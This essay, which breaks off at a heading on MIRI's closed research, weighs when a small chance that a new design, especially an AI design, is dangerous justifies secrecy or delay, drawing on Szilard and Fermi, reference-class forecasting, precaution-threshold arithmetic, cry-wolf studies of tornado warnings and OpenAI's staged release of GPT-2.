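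When Joliot's paper appeared, Fermi argued that there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because a chain reaction depended on the number of neutrons per fission, which nobody had published yet. While a senior colleague considered the matter, Szilard's friends telegraphed Paris and wrote to Britain, where two prominent physicists promised their support. Niels Bohr, who was visiting the United States, went along with the plan for secrecy, although he doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion or that anyone could keep the important results from military experts.

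The French group would not join. Joliot disliked secrecy in principle, and he and his colleagues did not believe that every laboratory would keep to an agreement that seemed to come from two refugees. If others published first, the French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They also expected copies of any privately circulated papers to reach Germany and the Soviet Union. Both groups published their results that spring.

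More than a year passed before physicists were withholding nearly all such work, and by then they had more to hide. In the spring of 1940, researchers in the United States found that carbon could be used in a nuclear reactor and that a reactor could produce plutonium. In Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls worked out that it was possible to isolate enough uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, for a bomb. These results stayed unpublished. The plutonium finding led to the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki, and the uranium-235 finding led to the one that destroyed Hiroshima.

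### Checking the story

The conversation about ten per cent comes from Szilard, who described it on tape about twenty years later. Writers who quote it from Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* are quoting Szilard at second hand. His account may still be true, but nobody else in the room left one to compare it with, and it makes him look good.

Retellings also tend to shorten the story. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website for a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, goes straight from the London street in 1933 to Fermi's "Nuts!", leaving out the failure of beryllium and the discovery of fission. This makes Fermi seem to be dismissing Szilard's 1933 idea, when he was actually judging a possible use of fission, which scientists had discovered only weeks before.

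Weart also says Fermi had doubts because fission seemed unlikely to release enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. On average, at least one neutron from each fission has to split another atom, and many escape or get absorbed first. Fermi still took the question seriously. By one account, he had roughly calculated how large a hole a kilogram of uranium would make in Manhattan, and he soon began experiments to test whether fission released neutrons. He disagreed with Szilard mainly about what to do in the meantime.

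Fermi, Bohr and the French were also right that the bomb people had in mind in early 1939, a mass of natural uranium weighing tons, would not have worked. A usable bomb needed either separated uranium-235, which nobody had yet seriously considered producing in quantity, or plutonium, which nobody had discovered. Szilard was right that fission was dangerous, even though nobody yet had a workable design.

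### Classes that nobody can leave

In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*, Yudkowsky draws a different lesson from the story. He thinks Fermi's mistake was to make an unfounded estimate of ten per cent, not to ignore a ten per cent chance of disaster. He argues that a chain reaction was the natural conclusion from what physicists already knew, and that there was no physical reason to think it improbable. Nobody had demonstrated one yet, but that would have been true even if one was possible. He suspects that Fermi was playing the senior sceptic, and would have said one per cent if he had foreseen Rabi's answer.

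Yudkowsky objects more broadly to lowering a probability by putting a person or an idea in an unpromising class. Szilard's chain reaction was an "amazing new energy source", and most of those come to nothing. Szilard also belonged among the people who think the fate of the world depends on them, most of whom are wrong. But anyone who notices a real danger to the world will belong to that last class. If people dismiss every warning from its members, they will dismiss the true ones too and could never recognise a real danger in time. Yudkowsky therefore rejects any such rule that would doom the planet if the danger were real.

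Yudkowsky also rejects the compromise in which Szilard modestly gives himself a tiny chance of being right but acts anyway because the stakes are so high. He thinks someone who really believed the chance was tiny would invent better refrigerators instead.

I think he is right about the rule but too hard on Fermi. He says that finding a chain reaction to be impossible would have meant learning some new physical fact. But nobody knew the number of neutrons per fission in January 1939, so physicists were going to learn something new whichever way it turned out. They had good reasons to expect some neutrons, since uranium has more of them in proportion to its size than the lighter atoms it splits into, and some might well come loose. But the surplus in the fragments could also shrink as neutrons turned into protons, and two neutrons per fission, the first estimate from Columbia, left little margin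 for a chain reaction. Ten per cent may have been too low, but Fermi had reason to doubt.

The outcome doesn't settle it either, since people tell this story because the chain reaction worked. Someone who had said 90% would have given that outcome nine times the probability Fermi did, which would be substantial evidence for the higher estimate if we had picked the case at random.

### The warnings we have forgotten

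Suppose 100 scientists each become convinced that an idea of theirs could lead to a terrible weapon, and two are right. Historians will write about those two and the eminent colleagues who laughed at them, but not about the other 98 or the colleagues who were right to laugh at those. A reader who knows only the histories could conclude that such scientists are usually right, when 98% of them were wrong. Szilard would have been among the 98 if he had stopped at beryllium.

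Vivid cases are hard to set aside even when people can see the statistics. Collins describes an experiment in which people chose a treatment for an imaginary disease. When a treatment worked 90% of the time, 90% of participants chose it if it came with a story about a patient who did well, but only 39% chose it if the patient did badly. When a treatment worked only 30% of the time, 78% chose it with the good story and 7% with the bad one. The story of Szilard could easily have the same effect on a builder deciding whether to trust a hunch.

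Yudkowsky's argument rests on Szilard's physics, so this doesn't refute it. If Szilard had better reasons than the other 98, he was right to be more confident than they were. But we can't tell how much better his reasons were from the fact that he turned out to be right. To find out, we would need to compare his arguments with ones that sounded just as good but failed, and hardly anyone collects those.

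Hanson defended the outside view against Yudkowsky in their 2008 debate. He argued that it is very easy to invent a new theory about an unfamiliar subject and very hard to notice when it is wrong. He thought people should test their theories on familiar subjects, where data is plentiful, and apply the ones that survive to subjects like the future of AI. He looked at earlier jumps in economic growth, such as those that came with farming and industry. These had spread well beyond the people who started them, so he doubted that a small team with an advanced AI would suddenly get far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky replied that none of those jumps had involved minds improving their own design, so they were a poor guide to one that did.

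Hanson's class has only a few members, and he had to decide that they resembled AI in the ways that matter. That decision rests on a theory too, though it is simpler than Yudkowsky's and easier for other people to check. Both men relied on a judgement about what AI is like, which neither could get from counting past cases.

Enough evidence can overcome a low base rate. Suppose only 1 in 10,000 people who think they have found a danger to the world are right. Four independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 20, would raise one such person's chance of being right to about 94%. That person can't escape the reference class only if the listener discounts each result because cranks have results too. Yudkowsky objects to that habit, and Hanson's argument doesn't require it. But a slow and costly test may come too late, as Szilard feared in 1935.

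Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, argued in 2021 that people should stop saying "outside view", because the phrase had come to mean so many things, and name the method they were using instead. Some people use it for reference class forecasting, but others mean extending a trend, averaging several forecasts, deferring to experts, correcting for a known bias, or distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. The evidence that reference classes improve cost estimates for buildings has no bearing on whether strange-sounding ideas are false. Of the starting figures for the AGI design, only the one based on past designs comes from simply counting outcomes. The figure for well-funded projects depends partly on extending a trend, and the 90% figure is based mostly on an argument from physics.

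### Reasons to depart from a base rate

Kahneman wrote in McKinsey Quarterly that an outside view will show roughly where the answer lies "if the reference class is properly chosen". Forecasters can make the choice more honest by making it before they see the answer. Cantarelli and colleagues describe advice to start with a large pool of past projects and select from it by stated criteria, so that nobody can pick only the encouraging ones. Even then, narrowing the class to exclude cases that have little to do with the new one may leave too few to be reliable.

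People will want to adjust the starting figure. Flyvbjerg would let managers add less than the standard percentage only if they could show they were significantly better at estimating costs than the managers of the earlier projects. Flyvbjerg and Budzier warn that adjusting without objective evidence can reintroduce the optimism. They are also suspicious of claims that a team will spot risks early or pass them on to its contractors, because those claims are untested at the planning stage.

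The design needs to differ from past cases in a way that most of the failures did not. Just being different is not enough, since every past case differed from the others. Suppose 60% of failed AGI designs came with a new theory of intelligence. Even if every successful design would have one, a new theory has a likelihood ratio of at most 1/0.6, or about 1.7. If only 1% of the failures had passed a demanding test that any working design would pass, passing it would have a likelihood ratio of 100. That would raise the 0.5% chance for a design in the first class to about 33%.

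Kahneman and Tversky conceded that their procedure will almost never predict something exceptional. But they argued that a forecaster who isn't always right can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly picking out many ordinary ones, and they thought this was a bad trade-off in most situations. It may be a better one where a false alarm does little harm.

The same standard of evidence applies to a builder who claims that a design is safer than others of its kind. Feynman was willing to assume a lower failure rate for the shuttle's boosters than for earlier rockets, but one still far higher than NASA's managers gave.

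In 1934 Szilard had an interesting argument and a candidate element that depended on a mistaken figure for the mass of helium. This gave other physicists little reason to treat his idea differently from other speculation. They had a very good reason by mid-March 1939, when laboratories in Paris and New York had independently detected the neutrons he was looking for. Szilard had kept his patent secret on the weaker evidence, but doing so had required very little of him.

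## When a small chance of danger justifies a precaution

How likely a danger must be to justify a precaution depends on how much harm the precaution would prevent and what people would have to give up to take it. Szilard's evidence led him to keep his patent secret, but if he had used the same evidence to ask every physics laboratory in Europe to stop work, his colleagues would have been right to refuse.

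### Working out the threshold

Suppose a precaution costs C whether or not the danger is real. A real danger would cause a loss of L, and the precaution would prevent a fraction r of that loss. If the probability of danger is p, the precaution saves p × r × L on average. It is worth taking when that is more than C, which means when

p > C / (r × L)

A precaution is justified when the probability that a design is dangerous exceeds the action threshold, C/(rL). Suppose C, the work needed to keep the design secret, is one unit, perhaps a month of a small team's time, and L, the loss if the design is dangerous, is 10,000 units. If secrecy would prevent a fifth of the loss, r is 0.2, and secrecy would save 2,000 units if the design were dangerous. The threshold is then 1 in 2,000, or 0.05%. If secrecy would prevent only a fiftieth of the loss, r is 0.02 and the threshold is 0.5%.

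A builder who imagines what a criminal could do with the design is thinking about L. The fraction r is harder to picture but matters just as much. It is low if rivals will soon have the same design, if the secret is likely to leak, or if most of the danger comes from the builder's own use of the design. If secrecy can only delay misuse by a year, r is the share of the loss that the delay would prevent.

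The threshold also depends on whose losses the formula counts. The builder pays most of the cost of a precaution, but strangers would suffer most of the loss from a disaster. A builder who counts only a hundredth of the 10,000 units would set the first threshold at 5% instead of 0.05% and skip many precautions that the strangers would want.

### When the builder's confidence changes the decision

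In the earlier worked example, a builder's confidence raised the probability that a design would work and be dangerous from 0.1% to 0.15%. The table shows the average saving from secrecy at each probability in that example. Secrecy costs 1, so it is worthwhile when the average saving exceeds 1.

| Evidence about the design | Chance of danger | Saving if r is 0.2 | Saving if r is 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
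| The builder is doubtful | 0.025% | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| None | 0.1% | 2 | 0.2 |
| The builder is confident | 0.15% | 3 | 0.3 |
| One stricter signal | 2% | 40 | 4 |

If secrecy would prevent a fifth of the loss, it is worthwhile both before and after taking the builder's confidence into account. If it would prevent a fiftieth, it isn't worthwhile in either case. The builder's confidence would change the decision only if the probability at which secrecy becomes worthwhile lay between 0.1% and 0.15%, which at these costs means that secrecy would prevent between 6.7% and 10% of the loss.

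Other evidence can change these decisions. If the builder doubted the design, secrecy would not be worthwhile when r is 0.2. With a stricter signal, such as the design passing a demanding test, secrecy would be worthwhile when r is 0.02.

The gap between 0.1% and 0.15% is small compared with how uncertain people are about the threshold. Suppose someone thinks the threshold could be anywhere from 0.001% to 10%, with each tenfold range equally likely. The chance that it falls between 0.1% and 0.15% is about 4%. The stricter signal moves the probability from 0.1% to 2%, and the chance that the threshold falls between those two values is about a third.

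Ignoring the builder's confidence is also a small mistake. If the threshold is just above 0.1%, someone who ignores that confidence will skip a precaution that would have saved, on average, about one and a half times its cost. The net loss is about half the precaution's cost, and smaller for any higher threshold.

Sometimes the chance that a design will work is irrelevant to whether a builder should publish it. If publishing a wrong idea does roughly nothing, as the LessWrong commenter who habitually keeps quiet assumed, then so does hiding one, and secrecy matters only if the idea is right. A builder who is 1% sure and one who is 90% sure should then make the same choice, based on whether publishing a working design would do more harm than good. In practice, hiding a wrong idea does have a downside, because the builder may spend years on it without hearing from anyone who could have found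 the mistake.

### "Too high a probability"

In 2010, LessWrong users argued over whether one of them should be posting a series of articles on how to build AGI. Some thought the writer should join a group of responsible researchers and share results only with them. Another user found it absurd to worry about the articles, and said Hanson put the probability of a hard takeoff at less than 1%. In a hard takeoff, an AI improves itself so quickly that people have little time to react. Someone replied that even at 0.1%, they wouldn't want "public discussion of how one might build an AI".

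Another user recalled that Hanson doubted he had ever given the figure attributed to him, but the reply didn't depend on that figure. The person who wrote the reply quoted an argument that, because galaxies last for billions of years, reducing the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would be worth delaying technological progress by more than 10 million years.

At that rate, almost any precaution is justified. Suppose the chance of a disastrous hard takeoff is 0.1%, and silence on the internet would prevent one in a hundred such disasters. Silence would then reduce the risk by 0.001 percentage points, which would justify a delay of 10,000 years. If the chance of disaster were a thousand times smaller, silence would still justify a delay of ten years. So the argument depends almost entirely on the size of the loss rather than on the 0.1% estimate.

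The commenter's 0.1% was also the chance that a hard takeoff would happen at all, but the relevant figure was the chance that publishing the articles would cause one. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the articles contain an important missing idea, and a 1 in 10 chance that somebody careless would use it before anyone else thought of it. Multiplying both by 0.1% gives a chance of 1 in 10 million.

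### Pascal's mugging

The mathematician Blaise Pascal argued in the 17th century that people should believe in God even if God's existence is uncertain, because the possible reward is infinite. Pascal's mugging is a modern variant of this argument with a finite reward. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises to come back tomorrow with a fortune. You think there is a one in a trillion chance that he is telling the truth, so he promises you a quadrillion times what the wallet contains. On average you would now gain by handing it over, and he can promise enough to make this true however small a probability you give.

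The threshold formula has the same weakness. As L grows, C / (r × L) falls towards zero, so anyone who describes a large enough disaster can justify any precaution. A builder can make L large enough by counting all the people who might ever live.

Some small probabilities justify precautions. Airline pilots reasonably plan before each take-off for an engine failure, although a jet engine fails only about once in 400,000 hours of flight. Engineers know that rate because they have counted failures over many millions of hours. But a builder who puts the chance that a draft design will end the world at 1 in 10 million has no such record to base the estimate on.

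*AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, an essay on the blog Thing of Things, similarly suggests that people who have learned to think with numbers can handle a chance of 1 in 100 or even 1 in 10,000, but will mostly confuse themselves at 1 in a billion. At that scale they would also have to consider every other far-fetched possibility, including ones that support the opposite conclusion. The optimizer's curse is also worst when estimates are this rough.

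Publishing the articles about AGI might cause a disaster, but it might also prevent one, and both possibilities matter. With about 8 billion people alive, a 1 in 10 million chance of killing everyone is an average loss of 800 lives, not counting future generations. That risk alone would be an excellent reason not to publish. However, one user in the 2010 exchange argued that open discussion on LessWrong would give people who care about safety a chance to make it a central concern. If the chance of this preventing a disaster is 2 in 10 million, publishing saves a net 800 lives on average. Nobody can tell a chance of 1 in 10 million from a chance of 2 in 10 million, so the calculation can't show whether publishing is good or bad.

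People who worry about AI often reply that they aren't talking about tiny probabilities. When the essay's author asked people who work on AI safety how likely humanity is to go extinct in the next decade, they gave answers like 10%, 20% or 50%, and occasionally 99%. The author's own estimate was about 1%, partly because it is unusual for the developers of a technology to say that it might kill everyone. The author also warned about groupthink, since 50% can sound moderate to someone whose friends all say 99%. But even 1% is not a tiny probability, and Rabi thought much the same of Fermi's 10%.

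Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance that AI will kill everyone doesn't need to imagine trillions of future people to conclude that governments should take precautions. This is a good argument for society as a whole, but a reader of the essay who works in AI safety pointed out that it helps an individual less, because one person's influence on the risk may still be vanishingly small. A lone builder can't use the 1% either, since it covers all AI and the builder needs the chance that one particular design is dangerous. For the design in the worked example, that chance is 0.15%, which is small but still large enough to reason about sensibly. The argument becomes a Pascal's mugging if the builder multiplies that chance by several more guesses and then offsets the smaller result with a larger L.

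### What a false alarm costs

Precautions have drawbacks besides taking up the builder's time. Delay keeps a useful design from people it would help, and a secret design gets less criticism. If a developer says a model is too dangerous to release and nothing bad happens, people may also pay less attention to the next warning, when the danger could be real.

This loss of credibility can be large enough to change the decision. Suppose secrecy does 1 unit of harm and would prevent 2,000 if the design were dangerous, so that it is justified when the chance of danger is above 0.05%. If a public false alarm also does 3 units of damage to the builder's credibility, the total harm is about 4 units and the threshold rises to about 0.2%. A 0.15% chance of danger would then no longer justify the precaution. A builder who keeps a draft private without raising an alarm avoids this loss, because nobody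 has heard a false warning that would make them trust the next one less.

The loss of trust after false alarms is known as the cry-wolf effect. Much of the research on it concerns tornadoes, because roughly three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, and both the warnings and the casualties are well recorded.

### Tornado warnings

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in parts of the United States with different false-alarm ratios, the share of warnings that no tornado followed. They allowed for other influences on casualties, such as the tornado's strength and the warning time. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths from a tornado were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries were 14% to 32% higher. Longer warning times prevented about as many casualties as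 false alarms added. Simmons and Sutter concluded that forecasters could not reduce casualties by catching more tornadoes if that meant more false alarms, or by issuing fewer false alarms if that meant missing more tornadoes.

These are large effects, but the study couldn't measure whether people had ignored the warnings. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, came closer by asking people what they had done within a month of a real tornado warning. The odds that people had protected themselves were about 18% lower for each extra ten percentage points in their county's false alarm ratio.

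The people in those counties didn't seem to know about the false alarms. About 65% of those interviewed rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although the actual false alarm ratio was over 50% in most places. People in areas with higher ratios didn't give significantly higher ratings after adjustment for other factors. False alarms that people haven't noticed seem unlikely to reduce their trust. Perhaps people still react to experiences that they don't remember when an interviewer asks, or perhaps these counties differ in some way that nobody measured. Trainor and colleagues urged significant caution about their result.

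A larger study didn't find the effect. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed more than 4,000 adults in the southeastern states, where tornadoes kill the most people. The average false-alarm ratio in their counties was about 87%, but they guessed 39%. The true ratio did not predict whether they had acted after a past warning. People who believed false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted. After a false alarm, 58% expected to be more likely to follow future warnings, although 44% also expected to be more critical of them. The survey was online and relied on people's own reports, which may not match what they did or would do.

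### Experiments on false alarms

Experiments avoid the problem of comparing different places, because the researchers decide who gets the false alarms. *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) reports an experiment with 2,000 people in the United Kingdom. Participants played ten rounds, each representing a season. They began each season with 500 points, worth real money, which they would lose if the weather was extreme. After seeing a forecast, they stated how much they would pay for protection. One group got accurate forecasts, another got too many warnings, and a third got too few. In the last season everyone got an accurate forecast, so any differences between the groups in that season came from what had happened earlier.

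| Forecasts in the first nine seasons | Offer after a warning | Offer after no warning |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 330 points | 170 points |
| Too many warnings | 305 points | 170 points |
| Too few warnings | 349 points | 202 points |

After a warning, people who had seen many false alarms offered about 8% less on average. The effect is real but small, given that almost half of their earlier seasons had included a false alarm. People who had lived through missed dangers offered more, whether or not they received a warning.

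An earlier experiment suggests that the wording of a warning matters too. In LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, but failing to salt before a freeze brought a large penalty. Very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions, and reducing the rate slightly made no significant difference. Participants followed the advice more often and made better decisions when the forecast also gave the probability of freezing. Another experiment, reported in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, likewise found that stating probabilities was more effective at getting people to take a precaution than flatly recommending it, and less vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect.

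A developer who announces that a model is too dangerous to release looks foolish if nothing happens. The developer can instead say that there is a 2% chance of serious misuse, and that this is enough to justify a three-month delay. People would then know to expect nothing to happen 49 times out of 50, and outsiders could check the reasoning and argue about the 2% or the downsides of the delay.

On this evidence, a few false alarms probably make people somewhat less responsive to later warnings but don't make them ignore those warnings entirely. Nobody has measured the effect for AI developers, though, and it could easily be larger for them. A company may gain customers and investors when people think its model is powerful, whereas a weather service gains nothing when people think a tornado is powerful. Outsiders who suspect that a false alarm was advertising have more reason to discount the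 next one. But staying silent to avoid false alarms is also risky. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues report in *False Alarms and Missed Events* (2015) that missed tornadoes also reduce people's trust in the warning service.

### GPT-2

The best-known alleged false alarm in AI is OpenAI's decision in February 2019 to hold back the full version of GPT-2. OpenAI explained the decision in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which announced the model. GPT-2 could continue almost any text, and about half of its attempts on familiar topics were reasonable, although it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate spam and abuse. OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped that withholding the full version would limit how many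 did so at first and give everyone more time to discuss the implications of such models.

OpenAI called the decision an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It also promised to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months. The press coverage left out much of this uncertainty and focused on AI research becoming too dangerous to release.

OpenAI first released a version of GPT-2 that was 8% of the size of the full model. Versions about a quarter and half the size followed in May and August, and the full model came out in November. By then OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of the model's writing out of ten, and the full version scored 6.91, barely more than the 6.72 of the half-sized one. This small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the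 full model. But a research centre on extremism showed that people could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI's program for detecting GPT-2's writing was also right only about 95% of the time, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on by itself.

The lack of misuse is weaker evidence of a false alarm than it looks, because the full model was unavailable for most of the nine months and OpenAI admitted that it couldn't know about every threat. Still, there is no well-documented case of GPT-2 causing the flood of fake news that people feared. In a later review of its more powerful models, OpenAI wrote that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) reports that by 2024 anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class from scratch for about $20.

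### Was it worth it?

Critics at the time mostly disputed r, the share of the harm that withholding the model could prevent. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) quoted several of them. Vanya Cohen, a recent graduate who had already recreated the model and published the result, argued that OpenAI was slowing research on countermeasures more than it was slowing copying, because models like GPT-2 were the best tools for detecting their own output. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, also thought a staged release would do little good because the work was so easy to copy. Oren Etzioni, who ran another AI institute, applauded the intention but questioned "all the fanfare". If they were right, the precaution could have been a poor one even if GPT-2 had been dangerous.

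Others defended OpenAI's decision to withhold the full model. The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, published an open letter asking OpenAI to release it, but also published *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, which argued that fake media had never been so easy to make and that developers should get used to considering misuse before a release. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that anyone who eventually builds AGI will need many past examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating some because AI had hardly any.

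Clark's defence adds something to the formula. If practising a precaution is worth D, whatever the danger turns out to be, the precaution is worthwhile when

p × r × L + D > C

When D is greater than C, the precaution is worthwhile even if p is zero, just as a fire drill is worthwhile in a building that isn't on fire. OpenAI did learn something from this drill. It tried out agreements for sharing models with outside researchers, who measured threats that people had only speculated about. Even Huyen thought the precedent might be useful. But a drill does the most good when everyone knows it is a drill. People who heard that GPT-2 was too dangerous to release, and later saw it released without much harm, could reasonably conclude that the warning was a false alarm.

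In March 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* said that the company used to expect AGI to arrive in one sudden leap. It said that developers in such a world can only practise by treating today's systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", as the company had done with GPT-2. OpenAI now expected a series of gradually more useful systems. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy at OpenAI who had worked on GPT-2's release, accused the company of rewriting history (Nolan 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). He said that none of the caution had depended on expecting a sudden leap. He granted that an immediate release would probably have been fine in hindsight, but denied that this would have made it responsible given what people knew in 2019. He feared that the company wanted to treat concerns as alarmist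 unless somebody had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

Brundage is right that the outcome can't settle the matter. Suppose one person in 2019 thought GPT-2 had a 10% chance of causing serious harm and another thought it had a 1% chance. The first gave a harmless outcome a 90% chance and the second gave it 99%, so the fact that GPT-2 proved harmless favours the second person by a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. If developers held back ten models that each had a 10% chance of causing serious harm, there would still be a 35% chance that all ten were harmless. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, similarly warned against concluding that OpenAI had been silly without understanding exactly why the decision was a mistake.

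The better criticisms are the ones people could have made in advance. OpenAI knew in February 2019 that others could copy the model, so it had reason to expect that withholding it would achieve little directly. However, researchers could use the smaller versions for almost all of the delay, which lasted only nine months. The precaution was probably a reasonable rehearsal with a small direct benefit. Its main drawback was that OpenAI lost credibility with people who thought it was a publicity stunt, though nobody has measured how much.

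Clark, who had moved to Anthropic, looked back on the decision in 2024. Willison quotes his comparison with financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen but is still unlikely to get the timing right. Clark had also come to prefer a few modest policies that would be good in any future over a confident bet on one risk.

### Precautions that are cheap to undo

Modest precautions need less evidence because a smaller chance of danger is enough to justify a smaller burden. The table gives invented figures for a builder deciding what to do with a new design. The loss from a dangerous design is again 10,000 units.

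| Precaution | Cost | Share of the loss prevented | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait a week and ask two trusted colleagues | 0.02 | 5% | 0.004% |
| Hold back the design for three months | 0.3 | 10% | 0.03% |
| Keep it secret permanently | 5 | 20% | 0.25% |
| Abandon the project | 50 | 90% | 0.56% |

At a 0.15% chance of danger, the first two are worthwhile and the last two aren't. The builder's confidence makes no difference to these decisions, since all four would be the same at 0.1%.

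The thresholds in the table compare each precaution with doing nothing, which makes drastic precautions look better than they are when a milder one is available. For a builder who could hold back the design for three months, permanent secrecy would prevent another 10% of the loss for another 4.7 units. The threshold for going further is therefore 0.47%, almost twice the figure in the table.

A temporary precaution also gives the builder time to learn more before publishing, which is hard to undo. Suppose the builder can use the three months to run a test that 60% of dangerous designs and 3% of other designs would pass. If the design starts with a 0.15% chance of being dangerous, it has about a 3% chance of passing. If it passes, the chance of danger rises to 2.9%, and permanent secrecy is easily worth its 5 units. If it fails, the chance of danger falls to 0.06%, and the builder can publish.

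The builder can calculate the value of waiting for a test before deciding on permanent secrecy. If the design were dangerous, permanent secrecy would prevent a loss of 2,000 units, and the builder would choose it in 60% of those cases. With a 0.0015 chance of danger, the average loss prevented is 0.0015 × 0.6 × 2,000, or 1.8 units. The builder would choose permanent secrecy only 3% of the time overall, losing an average of 0.15 units by doing so. The test is therefore worth about 1.65 units, several times the 0.3 units lost to the delay. Permanent secrecy without a test would have lost 5 units and saved an average of only 3. A builder can thus have good reason to wait even when the evidence falls well short of justifying permanent secrecy.

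This depends on the builder making a decision when the three months are over. OpenAI helped itself do so in 2019 by announcing that it would return to the question in six months, which it did. A builder who plans to publish on 1 June unless the design passes the test loses 0.3 units, with perhaps a small chance of losing more. One who plans to publish once sure that the design is safe has set no date or test, and may lose the full 5.

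## How secrecy hides the evidence about a design

A builder who hides a design without setting a date or a test for releasing it shuts out the people most likely to find its flaws. Other precautions rarely do this, because a company can postpone a release, guard a prototype or limit who uses it and still let outsiders study the design for mistakes. Outsiders who haven't seen the design can't show that it won't work, so the builder may go on believing in it whether or not it does.

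Suppose 100 builders each believe in their design, and 10 of the designs are good. If all 100 builders publish, critics find a fatal flaw in 80% of the bad designs within a year. That leaves 10 good designs and 18 bad ones, so a surviving design has a 36% chance of being good. If all 100 keep their designs secret, only their colleagues can look for flaws, and they find a fatal one in perhaps 20% of the bad designs. That leaves 10 good designs and 72 bad ones, so a surviving design has a 12% chance of being good. A secretive builder can truthfully say that nobody has refuted the design in a year, but hardly anyone has had the chance. If critics and colleagues keep finding flaws at the same rates, a bad design lasts an average of 1.25 years when published and five years when kept secret.

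Builders' confidence also affects how much criticism they get. Builders who doubt that a design will work have little reason to hide it, so they show it to people and learn what is wrong with it. They miss this criticism when they are certain that a design will work and be dangerous, because they tell nobody about it. The most strongly held beliefs therefore get the least testing, and an unfounded belief can survive without anyone being dishonest.

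Expecting AGI soon can reduce criticism, even when nobody is trying to keep a secret, by leaving other researchers with less work to check. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the Alignment Research Center, says that people who think AGI is two years away may feel they have no time to write up their work.

### Secret reasons for expecting AGI soon

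In 2019 Jessica Taylor made a similar argument about whole groups of people in *The AI Timelines Scam*, an essay about forecasts that AGI would arrive soon. She had been a researcher at one such group, MIRI, from 2015 to 2017, as she recounts in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*.

Taylor thought that money and influence were pushing people towards early dates for AGI. By "scam" she didn't mean that they were all lying. In the discussion that followed she compared the situation to Bernie Madoff's pyramid scheme, which would have worked in the same way however much he admitted to himself. Her point about secrecy goes roughly like this:

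1. A group says that AGI will probably arrive soon.
2. It won't publish its reasons, because they might help somebody build AGI even sooner.
3. Outsiders who want to prepare for AGI have to trust the group's judgement, and perhaps give it money.
4. If they express doubts, the group can answer that they haven't seen the reasons.

Groups with excellent reasons and groups with terrible ones can both say that their reasons are secret. If both kinds of group say it equally often, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the claim doesn't help outsiders judge whether the reasons are good.

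Several people on LessWrong disagreed with the essay. One accepted that businesses were probably too optimistic about AGI but pointed out that this didn't make AGI distant. They thought someone could write an equally convincing essay about bias towards late dates for AGI, or towards either American political party. Others said that many AI researchers preferred late dates because they sounded respectable, and because the researchers feared losing their funding when the excitement collapsed. Taylor replied that she wasn't claiming the opposite of whatever businesses believed.

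Progress since 2019 has been faster than most forecasters expected, so her doubts about early dates for AGI now look weaker. Her point about secrecy doesn't depend on those doubts, because even a group that is right about AGI can leave outsiders unable to distinguish it from one that is wrong.

Other critics defended keeping some reasons private. One imagined a researcher called Alice who worries that terrorists will turn to biological weapons. Somebody writes that such weapons are too hard to make and that countermeasures are a waste of money. Alice could prove them wrong by listing the steps, but she would rather lose the argument than make the steps public. Another commenter added that Alice may not even be able to say why she can't explain, so everyone else has to decide whether to take her word for it.

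Secrecy also distorts the public debate. People who find the dangerous argument convincing don't publish their views, so a reader who sees only published opinions hears too much from the doubters. Taylor said that she would have written a very different essay, or none, if she had thought the technical case for early AGI was any good.

One commenter suggested a compromise in which forecasters publish their probabilities and say how far these rest on reasons they won't share. Suppose a builder announces a 30% chance of AGI within ten years and adds that public evidence alone would have led them to say 20%. The secret reasons raised the odds from 1 to 4 to 3 to 7, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 1.7. An outsider can now examine the public part and decide what to do about the rest. If the outsider thinks such private reasons are worthless three times out of four, the weighted average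 of the two figures is 22.5%. After ten years, everyone can see how good the forecast was.

Even a conclusion stated without its reasoning can reveal something. Another commenter mentioned the Space Shuttle, which the American government said would save money. By this account, the Soviet Union could see that the figures didn't support that claim, assumed that the shuttle had a secret use, and built a copy to be ready for it. If there had been a secret use, Soviet engineers might have found it by asking what the Americans knew. A leading AI laboratory has similar reasons to be careful about announcing a change in its forecast. An unknown builder has less to worry about, because few people will reorganise their research around a stranger's estimate of 30%.

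### MIRI's closed research programme

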